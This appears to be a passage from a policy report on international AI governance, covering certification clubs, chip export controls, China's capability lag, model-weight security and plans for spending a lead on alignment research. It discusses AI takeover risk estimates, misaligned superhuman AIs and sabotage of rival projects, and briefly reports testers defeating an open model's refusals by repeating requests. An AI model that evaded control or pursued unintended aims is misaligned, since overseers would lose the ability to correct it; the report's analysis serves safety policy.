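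In the version they sketch, a developer would need a licence to train and release a model using more than about 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Companies that use a lot of compute would need a separate licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

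Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export chips or models to it. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries whose laws impose these restrictions. Normally, when a state breaks an agreement, each of the others hopes that someone else will take the trouble to punish it. Here, a member that failed to enforce the restrictions could lose its own certificate, so members could avoid punishing a violator only by coordinating with each other. However, a stricter agreement is harder to start, and if one important market left, others could follow.

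The plan also partly addresses the fear of stolen secrets, because a domestic regulator would deal with each company and foreign inspectors would mainly examine the regulator. A small country that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies instead.

One model for this scheme is the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks are wary of dealing with a listed country, and governments work hard to get off the list. Pakistan went on the "grey list" in 2018, passed a series of new laws, and came off in 2022. The task force was gentler with Russia, a stronger state. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down Ukraine's requests to blacklist the country.

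Certification would be harder to enforce in AI than in banking. A payment leaves a record, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported car part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to develop further. The restrictions would work better on chips, cloud services and AI products themselves. The plan covers only civilian AI, which is reasonable because military agreements will take longer. However, a great power could then have its companies certified while its army raced to develop military AI.

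### A coalition against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues would start their treaty with the United States and China. A 2025 proposal would instead have middle powers form a coalition to prevent superintelligence and then press both great powers to join. Middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone. If they do nothing, each may have to ally with one of the racers and hope the winner respects its independence.

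Under one proposal, club members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing their AI services. If an outsider kept pursuing dangerous research, members would escalate to sanctions and embargoes, and finally to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each step together so that no single country faced the retaliation alone. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right to self-defense. Another proposal adds rewards, such as access to supervised compute and safe applications.

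These duties would start only once the signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The threshold protects early signatories from a conflict they would lose, but the population requirement is hard to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. The coalition would therefore need India or several of the largest developing countries, and according to Chatham House, many of those put access to AI infrastructure ahead of regulation.

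Critics also doubt that sanctions would work late in a race. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it victory in two to five years may accept almost any temporary loss. Washington could also offer members rewards, one at a time, for leaving the treaty. Supporters reply that the treaty could punish defectors heavily, and that a government is hard to tempt if it believes that even a successful American superintelligence would end its country's independence. That may be true, but few governments seem to believe this today.

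One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at relatively low cost to themselves. A small tariff meets that condition, and in his model it even benefits the countries that impose it. But refusing American AI services would immediately hurt hospitals and banks in the member countries, while American developers could still sell to a large market at home. An AI club would do better to begin with penalties that do its members little harm, such as barring developers that refuse inspection from public contracts.

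### What middle powers have to bargain with

The middle powers' best assets are things that American companies need. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking equipment, materials and memory that the American industry depends on. EU public authorities also spend about €2 trillion a year on supplies, works and services. Some AI talent is outside the great powers as well. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London.

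Middle powers also depend on the great powers' technology and can lose access to it immediately. In June 2026 an American export control order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain exposed to American decisions. Middle powers can turn to cheap Chinese open-weight models, but Brookings expects regulators and insurers to reject Chinese controllers in critical systems.

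Brookings proposes that governments commit part of their purchasing to one another's suppliers, starting in fields such as power grids, telecommunications and defence. Countries that contribute money, data or contracts would get access to shared compute and models. Outsiders would not have the same access, so this is a club, but its purpose is independence rather than safety. The plan would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national schemes could provide only tens of billions. More independent developers might also make the AI race harder to slow. The plan would help safety indirectly, because a government with a second supplier can enforce its rules against the first, which the EU still hesitates to do.

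Washington may object even to a modest version. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." Reuters could not determine whether officials would send it. The letter's immediate target seems to have been China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July with 29 founding members. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings warns that the wording could cover a group of middle powers that has nothing to do with Beijing. A Carnegie Endowment paper on middle powers likewise cautions that two superpowers still dominate international politics and that both may try to thwart activism by middle powers.

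Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, thinks that this view overlooks the power to convene, the influence a state or organisation gains by hosting talks where others negotiate terms. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) discusses AI standards with Washington, engages with Beijing's governance initiative, and builds technical skills with Delhi, without adopting any of their programmes. Turbov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and found that the bodies' aims were converging, although their methods differed. All the bodies wanted accountable algorithms and protection for personal data, for instance.

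These aims are much easier to share than a limit on frontier training, which would require someone to give up an advantage. Chatham House argues that no international forum has yet made substantial progress on governing AI, and that the UN's search for consensus risks producing only what the least willing member will accept. Middle powers can bring the rivals together, as Britain did with the United States and China at its 2023 AI safety summit, but Turbov's evidence does not show that they can then get either rival to accept a rule that requires it to give something up.

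### The institutes and the convention

After the 2023 summit, governments began to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their dangers. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of them in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have jointly tested the same models, in different languages and later as agents that carry out tasks. They have also compared their methods, which is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they phrase a question or score the answers differently.

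The network cannot demand access to a model or block its release, and China did not join. Two members, Britain and the United States, dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name matters less than the missing powers, since the network is developing the kind of agreed tests a club would need to certify countries.

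The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Governments that ratify the convention must identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge harmful uses of AI. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The EU intends to carry out its duties under the convention mainly through the AI Act.

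The convention has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It generally does not cover research until a system is tested or used in a way that could affect people's rights. Each government can apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures, a choice the United States wanted during the negotiations. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines.

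The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. Negotiators weakened the treaty partly to keep the United States in it. The United States signed under Joe Biden, but a signature does not make it a party, and Donald Trump's opposition to global AI rules makes ratification unlikely.

Weak duties are common in this field. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a system in which many organisations produce "soft law" (commitments without legal force), while states keep the final say over what they negotiate and carry out.

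### Starting small or including everyone

The choice between a strict club and a weak rule for all states depends partly on how much of the dangerous activity the club's members account for. Suppose the club cuts the activity by 80% among its members, while the weak rule cuts it by 10% everywhere. The club then achieves a larger total cut if its members account for more than an eighth of the activity. They must account for a larger share if some of the restricted work moves to other countries.

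Middle powers easily pass that mark as users of AI, but probably not as developers of frontier models. Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, and Brookings judges the Korean models to be below the best American and Chinese systems. A club of middle powers should therefore concentrate on how its members buy and use AI, and on the few supplies they control. For limits on training, even a weak promise from both great powers might cover more of the danger than an agreement among middle powers.

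Small groups are also easier to form. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that some tasks may be feasible only among countries that share aims or can move quickly. Trager and colleagues add that once a small agreement exists, its members can fall back on it in wider talks, so a reluctant state can no longer block the whole idea by refusing. The first members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, then tightened the limits to a near-complete ban as more countries joined.

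Weak rules for everyone can spread quickly without getting much stronger. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding principles on AI. By 2024, according to Turbov, they had become a baseline that the G20 endorsed and national strategies cited. Seven years after their adoption, the principles give governments a useful shared vocabulary, but they still do not oblige anyone to stop a dangerous project.

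Countries excluded from small groups may form their own. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that dissatisfied states might choose whichever forum suited them or create competing ones. China's new organisation and Pax Silica now look much like competing forums, although Kazakhstan has joined both. A certification scheme has an advantage because it can admit any country that meets the standard, whoever its allies are. Its members could begin with a few regulators and the tests that the institutes already share, publish the requirements for joining, and allow China and the United States to join on the same terms.

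## Controlling the supply of chips and models

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies in a few countries can make those chips or the machines that produce them. The governments of those countries don't need Beijing's consent to block sales, or a coalition large enough to punish every outsider. The United States has relied on this backup more than on any other in its rivalry with China. It has probably slowed Chinese developers by some months but done much less to keep dangerous models away from everyone else.

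### Where a supplier can refuse

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that AI's three main inputs are algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy or steal, so a government that wants to withhold an input usually starts with compute.

Production begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture the processors that Nvidia and other firms design. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data quickly enough. Most of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Developers then train models on thousands of these chips linked together in a data centre.

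| Stage | Who can refuse | How a buyer can get round the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography | ASML and the Dutch government | Make weaker chips on older machines |
| Manufacturing and memory | TSMC, the three memory makers and their governments | Stockpile, smuggle, or use slower memory |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, AMD and the US government | Buy through a front company, or buy gaming cards that fall below the legal limit |
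| Data centres | Cloud companies and the countries that host them | Rent through an intermediary |
| Trained models | The developer | Steal the weights, imitate the model's answers, or wait for an open-weight equivalent |

A refusal to supply gets harder to enforce towards the end of the supply chain. An advanced lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, while a trained model fits on a disk.

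Human enhancement doesn't depend on a single supplier in the way that advanced chipmaking depends on ASML. Many companies sell the ingredients for CRISPR, and fertility clinics in most countries already have the necessary microscopes and incubators. Governments can still restrict sales to particular buyers. In December 2021 the United States restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing military biotechnology that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The institutes could probably find most of what they needed elsewhere.

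### Two reasons to withhold AI

Governments may control chips and models to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other small hostile groups, or to slow a rival state. Washington and Beijing can both want to keep terrorists from getting a model that helps design pathogens. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar common interest in the 1960s, when they worked together on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during their own arms race. But Beijing will resist any attempt to slow China.

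Slowing China's AI development and keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists are separate aims, though officials often defend one policy as though it served both. Refusing to sell Alibaba 50,000 chips does little to stop a terrorist group, which could never have bought them, and checking the identity of customers who ask about pathogens hardly slows China's laboratories. The aims can also conflict, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an embargo gives China's government less reason to help Washington by restraining its own companies.

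### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences for selling China the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also claimed authority over foreign chips made with American technology, so that TSMC could not supply China instead.

The rule defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. A year later BIS switched to a measure called total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about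 2,400. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

American controls needed support from other governments, because Chinese factories could otherwise have replaced some American tools with Dutch or Japanese ones. The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted less advanced chipmaking equipment. In 2025, Taiwan began requiring licences for exports to Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

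The United States then began to reverse its policy. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January. The rule sorted countries into tiers and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration had blocked sales of the H20 in April, but by August it was allowing them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

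Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS adopted in January 2026. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and buyers had to screen their own customers. The government collected a 25% tariff. None of the listed conditions concerned how buyers would test or secure their AI models. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

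China turned out to be the main obstacle to the sales. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that the company said on 17 November it had stopped shipping them, and that its interim chief executive did not explain why. Jensen Huang, who had argued hardest for the sales, had lost his job as chief executive the week before.

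Even the chips that got through are enough to train a large model. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 of these chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is five times what Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, estimates the Chinese company Moonshot used to train its open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

### Rented, smuggled and home-made compute

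Chinese companies can use chips they don't own by renting them abroad. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred chip exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether this covered renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), a podcast script from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The script disputes the idea that America can't risk slowing down.

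A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts chip rental, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country on the American arms embargo list. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator later starts serving such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is American-owned and the seller reports the transaction.

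*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. At 40% of top speed, these chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than half the estimate for training Kimi K2.5. A laboratory can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments, but would struggle to train a competitive model in one place. It might spread the work over several data centres, although the rule counts linked centres together.

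The rule's legal basis is weaker. BIS now says the 2023 rule already banned this kind of renting. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its regulations, and notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, which suggests that the government was divided. Companies that relied on the earlier guidance have a decent argument in court.

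Early reactions suggest renting had become a large business. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, though Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips.

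Smuggled chips are much harder to count. American prosecutors accused one network of moving, or trying to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, but a court case covers only what investigators found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A study reported by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States never allowed China to buy. The patterns would be the same whether the chips were smuggled or rented.

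Enforcement by a third country can still make a large difference. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia required permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

China's own chip production is still small. 80,000 Hours cites estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China each year, and that only about 16% of this year's Huawei AI chips use Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Before the rule on renting, 80,000 Hours forecast that American chips would provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

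### How far behind China is

The most useful way to measure the gap is to find the older American model that performs as well as a new Chinese one, then count the months between their releases. Epoch combines many public tests into one capability score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier leading models and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. To allow for errors in the scores, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of simulated comparisons. If the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

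Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking ability of leading open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), ran its own evaluations.

| Tester | Chinese model | Months behind | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter count | Combined score from many public tests |
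| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 | 70 short hacking tasks |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 | Long simulated attacks on whole networks |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | CAISI's suite of benchmarks |

The results differ partly because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

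Bloomberg Intelligence gave a very different impression in October, when it put the top Chinese models just 3% behind US models on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. A percentage doesn't show how many months it would take to close the gap, and scores on any test bunch together as the leaders approach the maximum. Also in October, Epoch found a lag of six to seven months in hacking.

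80,000 Hours puts China's overall lag at six and a half months, and cites an estimate that its shortage of compute should put it 13 months behind. Distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, may explain much of the difference. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap and helps as much as having four times as many chips.

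These figures fit a simple pattern in which the lag grows by the same amount each time America's advantage in compute doubles. The advantage is about 16 to 1, or four doublings, so a 13-month lag without distillation works out to 3.25 months per doubling. If distillation makes China's chips four times as effective, the effective advantage falls to 4 to 1, or two doublings, and the lag falls to 6.5 months. The estimates may share assumptions, so the fit is not independent confirmation, but it gives a sense of scale. Halving China's compute would add about three months to the lag, and ending distillation would add more than six. This pattern must break down before the lag reaches zero, because a developer that imitates needs a stronger model to copy.

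The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The gap between Chinese and American models may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

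### How long a denied capability stays denied

For a terrorist or criminal group, the important date is when someone publishes a sufficiently capable open-weight model. UK AISI calls the time before then a preparation period, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a dangerous model in January and releases it, with safeguards, in March. If open-weight models match public releases four to seven months later, an equivalent will become available for anyone to download between July and October. Defenders who had access from January get six to nine months to prepare. Withholding the model for longer would extend that period and prevent rivals from distilling it in the meantime.

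The lag varies by ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and UK AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict when open models will repeat that jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American testers later found Moonshot's newer model ahead of GLM-5.2 but still unable to complete the hardest attacks on their test.

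Less impressive models can already do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year.

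A model's refusals offer little protection once its weights are public. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, the British testers repeated the request a few times until it complied. So controls on supply can delay a small group's access to a capability by months, and perhaps by a year if the group can afford only ordinary computers. That delay is long enough to patch a browser, but probably far too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

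### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run at once and can strip out the safeguards. If an American company is six months ahead, the theft eliminates its lead for that model, although the thief still needs chips to run it. A small group might also steal a model and could then give it to anyone.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting faults in the software that runs the model. It describes five levels of security, the highest of which should resist most operations by the most capable states. RAND thought companies would need help from government security agencies to reach that level. The report recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and using hardware that keeps the weights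 encrypted even while the model is running.

The size of a model offers some protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the company limits its outgoing connection to one megabyte a second, copying the file takes about eleven and a half days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such limits. Bandwidth limits do not help against an employee who can walk out with a disk, or against distillation, which requires only the model's answers. To prevent distillation, a company has to identify customers who use many accounts or hide behind resellers, which becomes harder the more openly it sells its service.

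The November rule formally repealed the licence requirement for exporting closed weights, which the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced. Although thieves would have ignored the requirement, it could have let the US government insist on better security before an American company stored its best model in a foreign data centre.

### Non-proliferation plus norms of use

Emery-Xu and colleagues propose organising such controls internationally under a scheme they call NPT+, after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear sites. In return they could use nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and a separate norm against using them has held since 1945.

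Under NPT+, the leading powers could keep their AI systems but would prevent others from getting dangerous ones and accept limits on their own conduct. The promise that Trump and Xi reportedly made about military decisions is one such limit. Neither power would have to let foreigners inspect its laboratories, so NPT+ would require much less of them than a common regime. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies.

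Emery-Xu and colleagues also doubt that NPT+ would be enough on its own. Specialists handle nuclear material in guarded plants, whereas billions of people will use AI on ordinary devices, and anyone can copy software. Developers could keep advanced models on their own computers and let users reach them only through a controlled interface, but states would have to agree on this before the models spread. NPT+ would also leave the great powers free to race each other, so a leading laboratory could still have an accident. They conclude that it is too early to choose between NPT+, verified limits on development, and an international monopoly on advanced AI.

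Open-weight models are the hardest part of the supply to control today. The House committee describes their release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on China. If that is right, Beijing would have to give up a commercial advantage to stop the most dangerous releases. OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models too, so Washington would need to accept the same limit.

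Countries without frontier AI would also want something in return, as the non-nuclear states did. The obvious offer is reliable access to the leading models, but these countries saw in June how quickly an American order could cut that off.

### Bargaining power or self-sufficiency

Supporters of chip controls argue that if China expects to lose the race, it will prefer limits on both sides, and that Washington can offer to lift the controls as part of a deal. Meanwhile, any lead the controls produce might allow more time for safety work. Critics reply that an embargo pushes China to learn to make its own chips, after which Washington has nothing left to withhold, and that it worsens the security dilemma.

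Controls have worked as bargaining power at least once. In late 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new restrictions on rare earth exports. The deal secured minerals but did nothing for AI safety. Controls also have not prevented talks. The Shenzhen summit went ahead even though China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures against the rule on renting, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports.

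Huang proposed countering Chinese self-sufficiency by selling China more chips, so that its developers would stay dependent on Nvidia. The H200 was a fair test of this idea, and Beijing largely refused delivery to protect its own chipmakers. China had been subsidising chip production since well before 2022, so ending the controls would not end its drive for independence. The controls have probably sped up that drive by giving Huawei customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

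A wider American lead also gives China more reason to want equal limits and the United States less reason to accept them. If Washington wants an agreement, it should say what China could do to have particular controls lifted, and it should do so while China still needs American chips. Washington settled for a 25% tariff when it approved H200 sales to China, but it could have asked the buyers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons before publishing the weights.

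## One state builds a lead and spends it on safety

The United States is roughly half a year ahead of China in AI. This lead can make people safer if the United States slows down before its rivals catch up and uses the time to make its systems trustworthy. Without that slowdown, it can just reach superintelligence half a year sooner. The strategy's main attraction is that it doesn't require China's agreement, but the US government or American AI companies have to give up part of a hard-won advantage.

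The leader first pulls ahead by buying more chips, guarding its research, merging domestic projects or holding rivals back. It keeps making its AI more capable until the AI is close to the point where a mistake could be catastrophic, then pauses. Researchers use the pause to work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Once they trust their methods, the leader builds the stronger system and decides whether to share what it has learned, impose terms on everyone else, or negotiate.

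*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The plan is for a careful company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. Such a company should normally pause late, when its AIs are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research from people. If AI assistants make safety research three times as fast (an invented figure), a six-month pause yields 18 months of work, compared with six if the company had paused before the assistants were useful. But the company won't yet know whether it can trust the assistants. It also can't use its whole lead on the pause, because even AIs it trusts will need time to design trustworthy successors while rivals catch up.

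A pause may shorten a lead by less than the length of the pause. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If Chinese laboratories could advance at only half their usual speed without new American models to imitate or steal, a six-month lead would last through a year-long pause. Greenblatt and Larsen likewise consider an early slowdown "basically free" when China depends mostly on leaked American work, as long as the other American companies also slow down.

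### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, ranked from the most political will to prevent an AI takeover to the least. Each allows a different amount of time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
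| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | No lead set aside |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D, which is close to today's situation, and 75% under Plan E, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. His estimates for Plans B and C fall between those for A and D. The essay reports that by July 2026 he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove 84% of the risk on his earlier estimates and 58% on the newer ones.

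These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can test them. His estimate for the best plan nearly tripled within a year. In a roadmap he later wrote with Larsen, the two concede that a takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" even for a company that follows Plan C. That fits poorly with a 45% risk under Plan D, which is the worse plan. The order of the plans is easier to defend than the percentages, since each step up adds time and people.

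Plans B and C are the versions of the strategy that rely on a lead. A government can make all its companies slow down together, but a company can slow only itself. If it is six months ahead of China but two months ahead of its nearest American competitor, it has only two months to use for safety work. Greenblatt nevertheless concluded in 2025 that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where company staff and managers matter most.

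### "Burn the lead" and the ways out of a race

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, uses the same letters. Most of the project's staff tentatively agree with him. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Under Marsh's Plan B, which he also calls "burn the lead", the United States gets at least a year ahead, builds the most capable AGI it can still control, and uses the lead to have AIs do alignment research. It works with projects that cooperate and sabotages those that don't, including Chinese ones.

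Marsh prefers an agreement because he can't see a good way for the race to end. He describes four possible exits:

- The United States keeps control of its AI, gains a decisive advantage, and imposes its will on China and everyone else.
- It hands control to superhuman AIs early, which might bring that advantage sooner, although the AIs may not share human aims.
- China sees one of these coming and escalates, perhaps to a world war.
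- The two countries make a deal later, when years of hostile chip production have made it harder to verify.

The first exit requires the United States to solve alignment and then dictate terms to a nuclear-armed country. The second skips the safety work that was supposed to justify the lead. The late deal is the best of the four, but it amounts to Plan A under worse conditions.

Greenblatt and Larsen describe a gentler option, in which the leader gives its alignment method to its competitors. Whether that works depends on how much extra compute or time the method requires, which the leader won't know until it has done the research. If a safe system needs 2% more compute than an unsafe one, a rival that also fears losing control has good reason to adopt the method. If a safe system takes twice as long to build, a rival that is trying to catch up will probably ignore the method, and the leader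 would have to outpace its competitors, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them.

They also consider having the leader stop and let others overtake it. The leader would put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever builds superintelligence. This sacrifice would signal sincerity in the way Osgood's strategy relies on, but they think chief executives are very unlikely to accept the plan.

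Human enhancement is another exit, because people with faster minds might be able to supervise superintelligence without having to trust it. The most promising route in the time available is whole brain emulation, running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that powerful AIs could achieve this in three to five years with a huge effort that might cost trillions of dollars. The one to three years available under Plan B would rarely be enough, and they call the idea almost hopeless under Plan C.

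### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

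Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can let it win and expect *s*(1 − *e*). Or the runner-up can win the race by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly what it can expect. Cutting safety does not pay as long as

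*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

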